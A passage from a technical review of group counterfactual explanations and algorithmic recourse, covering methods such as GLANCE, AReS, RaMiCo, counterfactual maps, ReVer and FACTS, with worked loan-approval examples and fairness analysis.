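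The algorithm chooses counterfactuals by coverage, without considering their distance from the originals. Over 40 cases prepared for a user study, Warren and colleagues found no significant difference in distance between these counterfactuals and individual ones (p = 0.197), and both kinds always changed two features. This is weak evidence that sharing a change doesn't increase distance, because they picked cases near the decision boundary, kept only groups for which the algorithm had found a shared explanation, and wanted the two sets of explanations to be comparable. The individual counterfactuals were also not the closest possible. For example, Mary's used 62 hours when 50 would have been enough.

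### A short list of actions

Kavouras, Psaroudaki and colleagues (2024) object in *GLANCE* that a direction with many lengths is a long list of changes. The three applicants who need £1,000, £2,000 and £6,000 share a direction but receive three different instructions, and a thousand applicants might receive a thousand. They prefer a few fixed "actions", each of which adds a vector to the numerical features and sets categorical features to target values. Two actions would be nearly as good for the three applicants. If two of them earn £2,000 more and the third earns £6,000 more, the average increase is £3,333 instead of £3,000.

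Good shared actions are hard to find. Choosing among the best individual counterfactuals may not work, because the best shared action may not be the best one for any individual. If one applicant needs £2,000 more income and another needs £2,000 less debt, the only single action that works for both is to raise income by £2,000 and reduce debt by £2,000.

Their main algorithm, C-GLANCE, first divides the refused applicants into many small clusters. For the average member of each cluster, it generates several different actions that would lead to approval. It then repeatedly merges the two clusters with the smallest value of

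$$d_1+d_2,$$

where $d_1$ is the distance between the clusters' average members and $d_2$ is the distance between their average actions. Students and retirees may look very different to a bank, but if both need about £4,000 more income, the second term helps to bring them together. When the number of clusters is down to the number of actions the user wants, the algorithm gives each cluster whichever of its candidate actions covers the most members. It can still miss a good compromise, since it only considers actions that it generated for the original small clusters.

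With C-GLANCE, each applicant uses the least demanding action on the list that works. A second algorithm, T-GLANCE, splits people into groups by features the user selects, such as age or occupation, and assigns one action to each group. This suits a policymaker who needs to say in advance which action applies to whom.

Kavouras and colleagues compared both algorithms with five others on five datasets and three types of model, allowing each method four actions. One method beats another outright if it is at least as good on both coverage and the size of the changes required, and better on one of them. C-GLANCE beat the other method outright in 39 of 72 comparisons and lost outright in one. Fast AReS was the other method in 14 of the remaining 32 comparisons. It usually required smaller changes but covered far fewer people. Among methods that covered at least 80 per cent of the group, C-GLANCE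 won outright in 32 of 45 comparisons and lost outright in one.

The limit of four actions removes GLOBE-CE's main advantage, so its poor results here are weak evidence of how it performs with free lengths. Its instability is more worrying. For the neural network on HELOC, its coverage averaged 43 per cent over five splits of the data, with a standard deviation of 47 points, so it must have covered nearly everyone in some splits and almost no one in others. With logistic regression on the same dataset, it covered 99.9 per cent in every split.

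The conflict between coverage and cost also remained with C-GLANCE. For XGBoost on HELOC, it covered 99 per cent of the group at an average cost of 20, while Group-CF covered 78 per cent at 5.6. Which result is more useful depends on the purpose of the explanation. A lender that wants to offer everyone a route to approval may need the higher coverage, but many applicants would find a change that large impossible.

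GLOBE-CE was still the fastest method, always finishing within 20 seconds. C-GLANCE typically took less than 300 seconds, and Group-CF up to 3,500.

### Finding groups, directions and lengths together

C-GLANCE forms its initial clusters before testing which actions work, and the user must choose how many clusters to form. Furman and colleagues avoid this by computing everything in a single optimisation. Members of a group share a direction, as in GLOBE-CE, and each has its own length. The algorithm starts with as many directions as there are inputs and gives each input a probability of belonging to each direction. Gradient descent then adjusts the directions, lengths and probabilities together to minimise the sum of six terms.

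Two of the terms are also used for single counterfactuals. One measures the distance from the original inputs. The other encourages validity by penalising a counterfactual until the probability of the desired class exceeds that of every other class by a set margin. With two classes and a margin of 0.1, a counterfactual with a 55 per cent probability of approval adds nothing to this penalty, so the term does not push the probability higher.

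The third term penalises counterfactuals whose density falls below a minimum. Furman and colleagues estimate density with a normalizing flow, a type of neural network, and set the minimum at the first quartile of the training data's density values. A counterfactual should therefore be at least as typical as the least typical quarter of the training examples.

The other three terms shape the groups. One pushes each input towards a single direction instead of a mixture, and another keeps the directions from becoming copies of one another. The last limits how many directions remain in use:

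$$\ell_k=-\frac{1}{\log K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_k\log p_k.$$

$K$ is the number of directions available and $p_k$ is the share of inputs that use direction $k$. For four applicants and four directions, the penalty is 1 if each applicant has their own direction, 0.5 if they form two pairs that each share a direction, and zero if all four share one. A split into three and one gives 0.41, so the penalty is lower for one large group with a few exceptions than for groups of equal size. This may be part of the reason a small group appears in the results.

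Furman and colleagues compared their method with GLOBE-CE and GLANCE in a test with one direction for the whole group. On images of digits, all of their counterfactuals were valid, compared with 30 per cent for GLANCE and none for GLOBE-CE. GLOBE-CE probably failed because random sampling is a poor way to find a useful direction among many pixels. On simple artificial clusters, 99 per cent of GLOBE-CE's counterfactuals were valid, and it moved the points about half as far as Furman and colleagues' method did (0.25 against 0.48). Their counterfactuals looked slightly more typical of the data there, and the density requirement may explain the extra distance. Their method needs a model with gradients, so it can't be used with XGBoost or other models built from decision trees.

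### Groups as an optimisation problem

Sampling, clustering and gradient descent can all miss the best answer. Operations researchers instead formulate the problem so that a solver can find the best answer and prove that no other is better.

*Generating collective counterfactual explanations in score-based classification via mathematical optimization* (Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales, 2023) gives each person their own counterfactual but keeps the number of features changed across the group small. Members share a list of features to change, such as income and debt, but the direction and amount of each change can differ between people. Under some assumptions about the classifier, standard solvers can find the exact optimum for datasets of moderate size. The method can also treat a fraction of the group individually, so that one outlier doesn't lengthen the shared list.

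In *Mathematical Optimization Modelling for Group Counterfactual Explanations*, Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024) compare sharing finished counterfactuals to deciding where to build warehouses. The refused applicants are the customers, the counterfactuals are the warehouses, and the difficulty of a change is the cost of transport. A group may share one counterfactual ("one-for-all") or split among several ("one-for-many"), as in the last two rows of the table for applicants A to E. The counterfactuals can be invented or chosen from real records. Choosing real records guarantees that someone with those features exists.

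The algorithm for the one-for-many version resembles *k*-means clustering. The user fixes the number of counterfactuals, and the algorithm minimises the total distance between people and the counterfactuals assigned to them. But the distance may be spread over many features, so members of a subgroup don't learn which few features matter.

Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe (2024), in *One-for-many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation*, look for the smallest number of finished counterfactuals that covers everyone. People with the same counterfactual may change only the same few features, so they must already match it on all the others. If only income could change, no two of the lender's five applicants could share a counterfactual, since they all owe different amounts. Sorting numbers into bands makes matches more common. If debt were recorded only as below £10,000 or not, B and D could share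 one counterfactual and A, C and E another.

There are far too many possible counterfactuals to list, so Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe start with one for each person and alternate between two problems:

- The first is to cover everyone with as few counterfactuals from the current list as possible, temporarily allowing fractions of a counterfactual. The solution also gives each person a weight. For any counterfactual on the list, the weights of the people it covers add up to at most one.
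- The second is to find a new valid counterfactual for which those weights add up to more than one. If one exists, the algorithm adds it to the list. If none does, no addition can improve the fractional solution.

With three people and a counterfactual for each, every weight is 1. A new counterfactual that covers two people has a total weight of 2, so it joins the list. Suppose the list eventually has a counterfactual for each pair of people, and no counterfactual can cover all three. The best fractional solution uses half of each pair's counterfactual, or 1.5 in total. A counterfactual can't be split, so at least two are needed. Two are also enough to cover everyone, so two is optimal.

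This method always has full coverage and validity, because in the worst case everyone keeps their own counterfactual. The conflict instead leads to a longer list. The objective doesn't include distance, so a short list may require large changes in the permitted features. Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe report that, on three datasets, the method was faster, handled larger problems and found better solutions than giving a solver the whole problem at once. They first described it as suitable for any black-box classifier, but the journal version, *One-for-Many Counterfactual Explanations by Column Generation*, adds that the classifier must allow a mixed-integer formulation, meaning that it can be written as constraints for the solver. This is possible for logistic regression and some neural networks.

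The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the result as a small set of shared "actions". Strictly, people share the features to change and the target values, but the size of the change can differ. For example, someone in the lowest income band needs a larger increase to reach the target than someone in the middle band.

A recent alternative is to share a function that turns any member's input into a counterfactual. The simplest such function is a translation, but others can stretch or squeeze the group. *Optimal transport group counterfactual explanations* (2026) limits this distortion so that similar people don't receive very different advice. For linear classifiers, the paper proves that finding the best function of certain types is a convex problem, so any locally best solution is also the best overall. Adding the same limit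 to a group method from Carrizosa and colleagues makes that method's problem non-convex, and the method performed significantly worse in the paper's experiments.

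## Can rules describe the regions where a model's answer stays the same or changes?

A rule can describe both a change and the region of the input space where that change is enough. For example, any applicant can check whether they meet the conditions in the rule "if you are salaried and owe at most £10,000, an income of £45,000 is enough". An analyst can instead test a shared change, such as earning £15,000 more, on every member of a group, but a new applicant can't tell from the results whether the change would work for them.

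Some rules hold for every possible applicant in their region, and others hold only for most. An algorithm that works from a model's outputs alone can usually establish only that a rule holds for most applicants, because it can't test every possible input. Proving that a rule has no exceptions generally requires access to the model's internal structure, such as the weights of a network or the thresholds of a decision tree.

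### Rules that name a group and its change

*Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020) introduced AReS, which summarises how people across a whole population could get a better decision in a short list of rules. Each rule is a triple $(q, c, c')$, where the condition $q$ names a subgroup, $c$ describes some of its members' current features, and $c'$ gives new values for the same features.

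The lender scores applicants by income minus 1.5 times debt and approves scores of at least 30. Suppose it has refused eight people. One rule is "For salaried applicants, if income is at most £40,000, change it to £45,000."

| Applicant | Employment | Income | Debt | Does the rule apply? | Score after the change | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | salaried | £30,000 | £10,000 | yes | 30 | yes |
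| B | salaried | £36,000 | £6,000 | yes | 36 | yes |
| C | salaried | £40,000 | £16,000 | yes | 21 | no |
| D | salaried | £27,000 | £4,000 | yes | 39 | yes |
| E | salaried | £42,000 | £12,000 | no | – | – |
| F | self-employed | £33,000 | £8,000 | no | – | – |
| G | self-employed | £38,000 | £14,000 | no | – | – |
| H | salaried | £35,000 | £9,000 | yes | 31.5 | yes |

The rule applies to five of the eight people and works for four of those five, or 80 per cent. Its coverage is 50 per cent, because it changes four of the eight decisions. Rawal and Lakkaraju use "coverage" differently, for the number of people a rule applies to, whether or not it works for them. By their definition, the coverage here is five.

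Adding the condition "and debt is at most £10,000" excludes C, and the rule then works for all four remaining people. For this lender, the narrower rule has no exceptions, because an income of £45,000 and a debt of at most £10,000 always give a score of at least 30. But someone who didn't know the formula couldn't conclude this from four successes. A rule that worked for only half of all applicants would pass all four checks one time in sixteen.

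An algorithm could keep narrowing its rules until none of them failed, but it might end up with one rule per applicant. In their experiments, Rawal and Lakkaraju therefore allowed at most 20 rules, seven conditions in any one rule and ten subgroups. Within such limits, AReS looks for the set of rules $R$ that maximises

$$\lambda_1\,[U_1-\text{incorrect}(R)]+\lambda_2\,\text{cover}(R)+\lambda_3\,[U_3-\text{featurecost}(R)]+\lambda_4\,[U_4-\text{featurechange}(R)].$$

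Here "incorrect" counts the people for whom the advice fails (one in the table), and "cover" counts those to whom some rule applies. The last two terms penalise changes to features that are hard to change and large changes to any feature. The constants $U$ only keep the terms from being negative, and the user sets the weights $\lambda$.

AReS also needs a cost for each feature, which measures how hard the feature is to change. Experts struggle to give such numbers, but they can say which of two features is harder to change. AReS turns these comparisons into costs with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the share of experts who call feature $i$ harder to change than feature $j$ is $e^{\beta_i}/(e^{\beta_i}+e^{\beta_j})$, where $\beta_i$ is the cost of feature $i$. If three quarters of the experts say that income is harder to change than the number of bank accounts, the cost of income is higher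 by about 1.1. In their experiments, however, Rawal and Lakkaraju drew the shares at random instead of asking experts, so the low costs they report for AReS are weak evidence about real effort.

The algorithm builds its rules from combinations of feature values that are common in the data. It must divide numerical features into intervals before it can list these combinations. *Global Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) points out that too few intervals give unrealistic advice, while too many take too long to process.

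Finding the best set of rules is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. AReS uses an approximate search that always reaches at least a fraction $\rho = 1/(k+2+1/k+\delta)$ of the best possible total, where $k$ is the number of constraints and $\delta$ is a small positive number. Rawal and Lakkaraju conclude that if the model offers everyone some route to approval, AReS gives wrong advice to at most a share $1-\rho$ of the people refused. With AReS's three constraints, $\rho$ is about 0.19, so the guarantee allows wrong advice for up to about 81 per cent of those people.

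AReS's advice worked for 40 to 100 per cent of the people refused, depending on the dataset and model, and 10 to 15 rules were enough to reach the best accuracy. But Rawal and Lakkaraju built the rules and measured their accuracy on the same half of the data, so the rules may work less often for new applicants. They recommend running AReS several times with different settings and printing each rule's accuracy beside it.

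An applicant may match several of AReS's rules or none, whereas a Counterfactual Explanation Tree gives each applicant exactly one change to make. *Rethinking Counterfactual Explanations as Local and Regional Counterfactual Policies* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2022) describes the method as dividing the input space with a decision tree and assigning one change to everyone in the same leaf. Applicants find their leaf by answering a few questions about their features, but the assigned change may not work for everyone in it.

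T-CREx, a method from 2024, also uses trees. It trains them to imitate the model, extracts rules for reaching the desired answer, and adds "metarules" that give the inputs for which each rule is the best option. The rules may be wrong where the trees imitate the model badly.

### Ranges that work with high probability

A rule can also give a range of values instead of a single target. Amoukou and Brunel's method first chooses which features to change and then finds a range for each. Write $S$ for the features to change, $\bar S$ for all the others and $\mathscr Y^\star$ for the desired answer. For an input $x$, the "counterfactual decision probability" is

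$$\mathrm{CDP}_S(x)=P\big(f(X)\in\mathscr Y^\star \mid X_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S}\big).$$

This probability is the share of people with the desired answer among those who match $x$ on every feature outside $S$. If $S$ contains only income, for example, it is the approval rate among people who match the applicant on everything but income. The method picks the smallest $S$ for which the probability is at least $\pi$, a threshold the user sets.

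It then looks for a box $C$, with one range for each feature in $S$, that satisfies

$$P\big(f(X)\in\mathscr Y^\star \mid X_S\in C,\ X_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S}\big)\ge \pi_C.$$

The left-hand side is the "counterfactual rule probability", the approval rate among matching people inside the box. Among the boxes where this rate is at least $\pi_C$, the method chooses the one that contains the largest share of matching people, which keeps the advice close to real data.

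To make a rule for a group, Amoukou and Brunel replace the single input with a region $R$, such as everyone aged 20 to 30 who earns between 20,000 and 45,000. The condition $X_{\bar S}=x_{\bar S}$ becomes $X_{\bar S}\in R_{\bar S}$, so the unchanged features may vary within the group's ranges. In their example, a 20-year-old who earns 35,000 for 25 hours a week would probably get a loan by working 35 to 50 hours and earning 40,000 to 50,000. A 25-year-old who earns 45,000 for the same hours needs 40 to 45 hours and 48,000 to 50,000. The rule for their group is 35 to 45 hours and 40,000 to 50,000. The 25-year-old could satisfy the group rule, but not their individual one, by working ten more hours for the same pay. A high probability for the group doesn't imply a high probability for each member.

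A high probability can also mislead people about where in the box to aim. Suppose the invented lender's applicants receive the rule "earn between £42,000 and £50,000 and owe between £4,000 and £10,000". If people were spread evenly over this box, the lender would approve 94 per cent of them. But applicants who want to change as little as possible will stop at the nearest edge. A, C and E, three of the original five applicants, would all end up with an income of £42,000 and a debt of £10,000. That scores 27, so the lender would refuse them again even though they had followed the rule exactly.

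The guarantee is therefore statistical. Amoukou and Brunel estimate the probabilities with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, and the estimates approach the true values as the data grow. The method works for any model, including those that predict a number, without dividing the features into intervals beforehand. An analyst can also apply it to recorded outcomes instead of a model's predictions, but the rules then describe who repaid their loans rather than how the model decides.

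### Rules from changing one feature

RaMiCo, which Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues (2025) present in *Region-aware Minimal Counterfactual Rules for Model-agnostic Explainable Classification*, builds rules from changes to one feature at a time:

1. It pairs inputs from one class with inputs from another.
2. For each pair, it copies one feature value from the second input into the first and runs the model. It repeats this for every feature on which the two differ.
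3. Whenever the prediction changes, it records the feature and its old and new values.
4. It averages the records that have the same feature, starting class and new class.

For example, suppose raising age from 30 to 35, from 32 to 38 and from 28 to 33 each changed a prediction. RaMiCo would combine these into a rule that the prediction changes when age rises from about 30 to about 35.3, with a standard deviation of roughly two years for each of the two ages.

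The pairs can come from near the decision boundary, from typical members of each class, or from random sampling. Pairs near the boundary show small changes that alter the model's answer, while pairs of typical members show larger differences between the classes. Gagliardi and colleagues use all three kinds so that the rules reflect different regions of the data. Because copying a value can create an unlikely combination of values, they also score each rule's plausibility with an isolation forest, which detects outliers.

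The averaged rule may fail even though every individual change worked. Suppose RaMiCo recorded the lender's original five income changes, such as from £30,000 to £45,000 for A and from £36,000 to £39,000 for B. On average, income rises from £35,000 to £44,400. If all five applicants earned £44,400, only B and D would qualify, because the rule omits debt. The standard deviation of the new incomes, about £6,400, is a sign that the records differ. Gagliardi and colleagues suggest splitting the records when the spread is too large, but a small spread doesn't prove that the average works. RaMiCo also finds no rule for inputs that need two simultaneous changes, such as an applicant who must both get a job and open a bank account.

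### A box in which every point gets the desired answer

People often don't carry out advice exactly. Suppose a loan applicant is advised to earn £45,000 but gets a job paying £44,500, or earns £45,000 but borrows another £100. The lender refuses the loan in both cases. Searches for the closest counterfactual usually stop at the decision boundary, where a tiny deviation can change the answer. If the boundary is straight and small deviations are equally likely in every direction, half of them lead to refusal. Offering several counterfactuals doesn't solve this if each is on the boundary.

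Maragno, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Regions of Counterfactual Explanations via Robust Optimization*, look for a whole set of counterfactuals instead. For an input $\hat x$ and a model $h$ that gives the desired answer when its output is at least $\tau$, they solve

$$\min_x\ d(x,\hat x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(x+s)\ge\tau\ \text{ for every } s \text{ with } \lVert s\rVert\le\rho.$$

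$\rho$ is the largest deviation the advice must allow for. If the norm measures the largest change in any one feature, the set is a box, and the applicant gets a separate range for each feature. In one example, a lender would approve the applicant at any salary between 50,000 and 54,200 dollars.

The constraint covers infinitely many deviations, so the algorithm adds them to the problem one at a time. Suppose A wants to be safe if income differs from the plan by up to £2,000 and debt by up to £1,000. Without deviations, the best target is an income of £45,000 and the original debt of £10,000. The algorithm searches for the most damaging deviation and finds that £2,000 less income and £1,000 more debt gives a score of 26.5. It adds this deviation and solves the problem again, which raises the target income to £48,500. The most damaging deviation now gives a score of exactly 30, so the algorithm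 stops. A is therefore safe with any income from £46,500 to £50,500 and any debt from £9,000 to £11,000.

To get this tolerance, A has to plan for £3,500 more income. Approval is certain inside the box, but the box leaves out some combinations that the lender would also approve, such as an income of £45,000 with a debt of £10,000.

Maragno and colleagues prove that the algorithm finishes for decision trees, tree ensembles and neural networks with ReLU units. The proof requires a model whose output doesn't jump when the input changes slightly. A tree's output does jump at its thresholds, so Maragno and colleagues replace it with a continuous function that gives the same classes everywhere except possibly on the thresholds. When the algorithm finishes, every point in the set has an output of at least $\tau-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance chosen in advance.

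The ranges apply only to numerical features, and categorical features stay fixed. A faster version for trees keeps the whole box inside a single leaf. On diabetes data, this version returned counterfactuals further from the original inputs, and the gap grew as $\rho$ increased.

Although the algorithm explains one input, its answer is useful for a group. Anyone with the same categories as A who enters A's box gets the loan, wherever they started. But the algorithm chose the box because it is close to A, so it may be a poor target for others. D earns £27,000 and owes £4,000, and could qualify with an income of £36,000, well below the box's minimum.

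Leaving room for people to follow advice imperfectly also doesn't protect them if the model changes. Maragno and colleagues give an example of this that contains an arithmetic slip, but their conclusion is right. Suppose a lender approves anyone with at least £1,000 in savings and ignores age. It tells a 50-year-old to save £2,000, which leaves room to fall £1,000 short. Then the lender retrains its model, which now subtracts £30 from savings for each year of age. The applicant saves exactly £2,000, but the model treats this as £500, so the lender refuses the loan.

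### A map of every region in a tree model

Each tree in a tree ensemble, such as a random forest, splits the data at thresholds, so the ensemble divides the input space into boxes and gives one answer throughout each box. The closest counterfactual to an input is therefore the closest point in any box with the desired answer.

Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026), in *Counterfactual Maps*, list these boxes once and search the list for every new input. For a box $H$ that runs from $a_k$ to $b_k$ in feature $k$, the distance from an input $x$ is the norm of the vector with entries

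$$\delta_k(x,H)=\max\{0,\ a_k-x_k,\ x_k-b_k\}.$$

An entry is zero if the input is already within the box's range for that feature. Suppose a forest approves loans in only two boxes. The high-income box covers incomes from £45,000 to £60,000 and debts up to £10,000, and the low-debt box covers incomes from £38,000 to £45,000 and debts up to £4,000. We count each £10,000 of income or £4,000 of debt as 1 and add up the entries. A is then 1.5 from the high-income box and 2.3 from the low-debt box, while B is 0.9 from the high-income box and 0.7 from the low-debt box. A's shortest route to approval is therefore to earn £45,000, and B's is to earn £38,000 and owe £4,000.

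A counterfactual map assigns every possible input to its nearest box. Inputs with the same nearest box form a group because they share a destination. Unlike clusters of similar applicants, these groups come directly from the model's regions and the chosen distance measure.

To avoid checking every box, the algorithm stores them in a tree of larger and larger enclosing boxes. If an enclosing box is further away than the closest box found so far, so is everything inside it, and the algorithm skips it. Khouna and colleagues prove that this always returns a closest box. They compared the method with three heuristics, which are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, and with OCEAN, an exact method from Parmentier and Vidal's *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles* (2021). OCEAN solves a new optimisation problem for each input. The table gives the results for forests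 of 100 trees. Times are in seconds for 1,000 inputs and include preparation. Distances are multiples of the smallest possible distance, and the percentages show the share of inputs for which the heuristic found no valid counterfactual.

| Dataset | OCEAN, time | Map, time | LIRE, cost | Feature Tweaking, cost | DiCE, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 1,146 | 602 | 2.3 | 1.6 (93.2%) | 2.8 (2.2%) |
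| COMPAS | 624 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 (41.4%) | 1.0 (15.1%) |
| FICO credit | 1,279 | 18.5 | 1.3 | 1.0 (63.0%) | 1.3 (16.6%) |
| Pima diabetes | 42,997 | 500 | 2.4 | 3.2 (79.3%) | 4.4 (1.0%) |
| Seeds | 5,072 | 129 | 3.4 | 1.9 (78.5%) | 4.8 (1.0%) |

DiCE, which Group-CF uses for its individual counterfactuals, produced changes up to 4.8 times as large as necessary in these forests, and 5.8 times as large on the diabetes data with only five trees. Feature Tweaking's changes were small on some datasets, but those results exclude the many inputs for which it failed.

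The comparison is somewhat unfair to the heuristics. DiCE aims for a varied set of counterfactuals rather than the closest one. LIRE considers only regions that contain training data, so its counterfactuals may be farther from the input partly because they are more plausible. Khouna and colleagues also had to write their own version of LIRE. Their map can exclude implausible regions too, but the user must choose them before building it.

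Preparing the map took most of the time on three datasets. On the breast-cancer data, OCEAN would be faster for explaining fewer than about 500 inputs, but on the diabetes data the map is faster overall, including preparation, by the 11th input.

An input can have several equally close counterfactuals that explain the model's answer differently. For one breast-cancer sample, both exact methods found counterfactuals at a distance of 8, but OCEAN's changed five features and the map's changed four. Khouna and colleagues note that their search could list all the equally close boxes.

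Few people could read the map, although Khouna and colleagues call it a form of global explanation. The search tree for the diabetes data had about 4.5 million nodes and took up 3.2 gigabytes. The COMPAS tree had 280 nodes, which is probably still too many to show a user. The map is more useful as a fast source of exact answers, which an analyst could use to build and check a shorter summary. Its guarantee holds for tree ensembles, and Khouna and colleagues expect the approach to extend to other models that give one answer throughout each box.

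### Regions where no permitted change helps

When a search finds no change that works for some applicants, an analyst may not know whether the search missed one or none exists. Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, look for regions where none exists. They first define the actions $A(x)$ open to a person with features $x$. Age can't fall, for instance, and a longer credit history requires a higher age. The actions that would help are

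$$\mathrm{Recourse}(x)=\{a\in A(x): f(x+a)=1\},$$

where 1 is the desired answer. If this set is empty, the person has a "fixed prediction". A region is "confined" if everyone in it has a fixed prediction and "responsive" if nobody does. Many regions are neither.

Suppose a lender gives two points for owning a home and one for a savings account, subtracts three for a past bankruptcy, and requires at least one point. Applicants can't undo a past bankruptcy, and those who have one score zero even with both a home and a savings account. They therefore form a confined region, while everyone else can qualify.

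The method, ReVer, proves such claims with Farkas' lemma, the theorem that a system of linear inequalities has no solution exactly when we can multiply the inequalities by non-negative numbers and add them to get a contradiction. For example, suppose $h$ is 1 if an applicant owns a home and 0 otherwise, and $s$ is 1 if they have a savings account and 0 otherwise. A bankrupt applicant needs $2h+s-3\ge 1$ to qualify, which is the same as $-2h-s\le-4$. We also know that $h\le1$ and $s\le1$. Adding $-2h-s\le-4$, $2h\le2$ and $s\le1$ gives $0\le-1$, so no bankrupt applicant can qualify. ReVer searches simultaneously for the largest confined box and the multipliers that prove it is confined.

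Farkas' lemma assumes that variables can take fractional values, which yes-or-no features can't. Checking every combination of these features in the HELOC credit data would require over $2^{42}$ cases. Lawless and colleagues prove that, for many common restrictions on actions, treating the features as continuous doesn't change the answer, which leaves four cases to check for HELOC.

ReVer was tested on logistic regression models for two credit datasets, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit, and a dataset for detecting automated Twitter accounts. Each region was a subgroup with the same values for unchangeable features, such as age. ReVer was compared with a simpler baseline that checks everyone in the training data who belongs to the subgroup. A region is a "blindspot" if the baseline labels it responsive although someone in it could have a fixed prediction.

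| Dataset | Regions | Responsive (ReVer) | Confined (ReVer) | Blindspots from checking the training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC | 155 | 54.2% | 0% | 37.4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 715 | 60.1% | 18.3% | 12.0% |
| Twitter accounts | 20 | 25.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

The simpler approach also wrongly labelled 20 per cent of the Twitter regions as confined, even though some possible account in each could have changed its prediction. ReVer makes neither error by design and took less than five seconds per region on average.

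Many of the blindspots on HELOC concern people who may be rare or nonexistent. Only 1.9 per cent of the regions had someone in the test data with a fixed prediction whom the simpler approach had missed. The figure was 3.1 per cent on Give Me Some Credit, but the full 15 per cent on the Twitter data. A larger population would probably reveal more such people, and a change in who applies might too.

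ReVer needs only the model and limits on the features, so outsiders can use it without access to anyone's records. Lawless and colleagues applied it to a public scoring system from Pennsylvania that uses 37 features to predict reoffending and classes scores under 5 as low risk. They held age and gender fixed but let everything else change, including criminal history. ReVer found two confined regions, where no one can receive a low-risk score whatever their criminal history. One rule they quote is "Age 21-25 and Male".

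That conclusion is exact, but it depends on the permitted actions. A 24-year-old can't change his age today but will leave the region in two years. Treating criminal history as fixed too, as it is for a real defendant, would increase the number of people with fixed predictions. The result also depends on the limits set for each feature, since a higher maximum income might let some applicants get approved.

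ReVer works only for linear classifiers. Lawless and colleagues expect that extending it to tree ensembles would require new algorithms, because the optimisation problem would become too large. Boxes may be an inefficient description even for linear models. When Lawless and colleagues searched among all plausible people, they stopped the search on each of the three datasets after ReVer had found 100 confined boxes.

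## Can group explanations show that a model treats some people worse?

People in two groups may both be able to get a better decision from a model, but one group may have to make larger changes than the other. Ley and colleagues call this a recourse bias against that group. Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, measure it by how far refused people are from the decision boundary, and train classifiers to reduce the difference between groups.

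The usual fairness checks can miss a recourse bias. Suppose a lender receives 100 applications from a town and 100 from nearby villages, and we know who would repay.

| | Town | Villages |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 54 | 54 |
| Approved, would default | 6 | 6 |
| Refused, would repay | 10 | 10 |
| Refused, would default | 30 | 30 |
| Average rise in income that refused applicants need | £3,000 | £15,000 |

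The lender approves 60 per cent of each group and makes the same errors in both, but to be approved, refused villagers need a rise five times as large as refused applicants in the other group do. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) argues more generally that a fair classifier doesn't guarantee fair recourse.

As with the two branches earlier, the gap doesn't prove that the lender's model uses addresses. But *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2020) argues that recourse is a fairness criterion in its own right, because it accounts for the effort people must make.

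Averaging only over refused people can also hide a disadvantage. Suppose every refused applicant needs £5,000 more to be accepted, but the lender refuses 20 of the 100 townspeople and 60 of the 100 villagers. The average among refused people is £5,000 in both groups, but the average among all applicants is £1,000 for townspeople and £3,000 for villagers. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) recommends averaging over everyone, so that the measure also reflects acceptance rates.

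### Searching for disadvantaged subgroups

*Fairness Aware Counterfactuals for Subgroups* (Kavouras, Giannopoulos and colleagues, 2023) shows that averages can even suggest bias against the wrong group. In its example, a company's model rejects five employees from each of two racial groups for promotion. The average cost of reversing the decision is 2 for the first group and 2.2 for the second, which suggests bias against the second. But the second average is higher only because one employee has a cost of 6. If changes that cost more than 2 are unrealistic, 80 per cent of the second group can get promoted, compared with 60 per cent of the first.

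Their method, FACTS, looks for such differences within subgroups. To compare men and women, for example, it works in four steps:

1. It lists combinations of features, such as "married, full-time, clerical job", that each describe at least 1 per cent of the refused men and 1 per cent of the refused women. Each combination defines a subgroup.
2. It collects combinations that are common among accepted people and uses them as possible changes. A change may alter only the features that define the subgroup.
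3. It applies each change to every member of the subgroup and records its coverage (the paper's "effectiveness") separately for men and women.
4. It scores the differences between men and women and ranks the subgroups.

One FACTS score compares the share of each sex that can get a better decision, either when everyone makes the same change or when each person chooses from the list. Others compare the coverage possible within a limit on effort, the effort needed to reach a set coverage, or the number of changes that reach it. Applying the same change to everyone can reveal differences that are missed by comparing the effort each individual needs. In the promotion example, a training programme might help two thirds of one race and nobody of the other, even if the easiest individual changes take the same effort for both races.

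Kavouras and colleagues applied FACTS to a model that predicts from the Adult census data whether someone earns over $50,000. Among sales workers aged 42 to 50 with a low-income prediction, switching to a managerial job changed the prediction for 40 per cent of the men. The share for women differed by 32 percentage points.

Another subgroup contained white people of the same age who had never married and lived outside a family. Changing their records to "married" altered the prediction for 70.5 per cent of the women, but no change on the list altered it for 70 per cent of the men. FACTS therefore gave this subgroup an infinite score for bias against men and ranked it first when comparing the smallest change needed to reach 70 per cent of each sex. The subgroup ranked only 2,950th on the gap in coverage, which was 11 points. With a threshold of 30 per cent, FACTS found no bias in this subgroup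 and ranked the sales workers first. At 70 per cent, it counted the sales workers as fair because no change reached that share of either sex.

Kavouras and colleagues chose both thresholds arbitrarily. They see the disagreement between scores as evidence that each captures a different aspect of how hard it is to get a better decision. This interpretation is reasonable, but the disagreement also means that an auditor could often determine the verdict by choosing the score after seeing the results.

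### Making the explanations fair

*Fair Recourse for All* searches for a list of up to five changes that serves two protected groups equally well, rather than looking for bias in a model. Its algorithm learns by trial and error, with rewards for changes that work for many people, work at similar rates in both groups and stay close to the original inputs. It can also require that both groups have the same number of widely effective changes.

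The paper distinguishes individual fairness (similar people should get similar advice) from group fairness, and combines them in a "hybrid" version. However, its objective for individual fairness only compares what share of each group can find a working change on the list. A short list makes similar advice more likely, but two similar people may still choose different changes.

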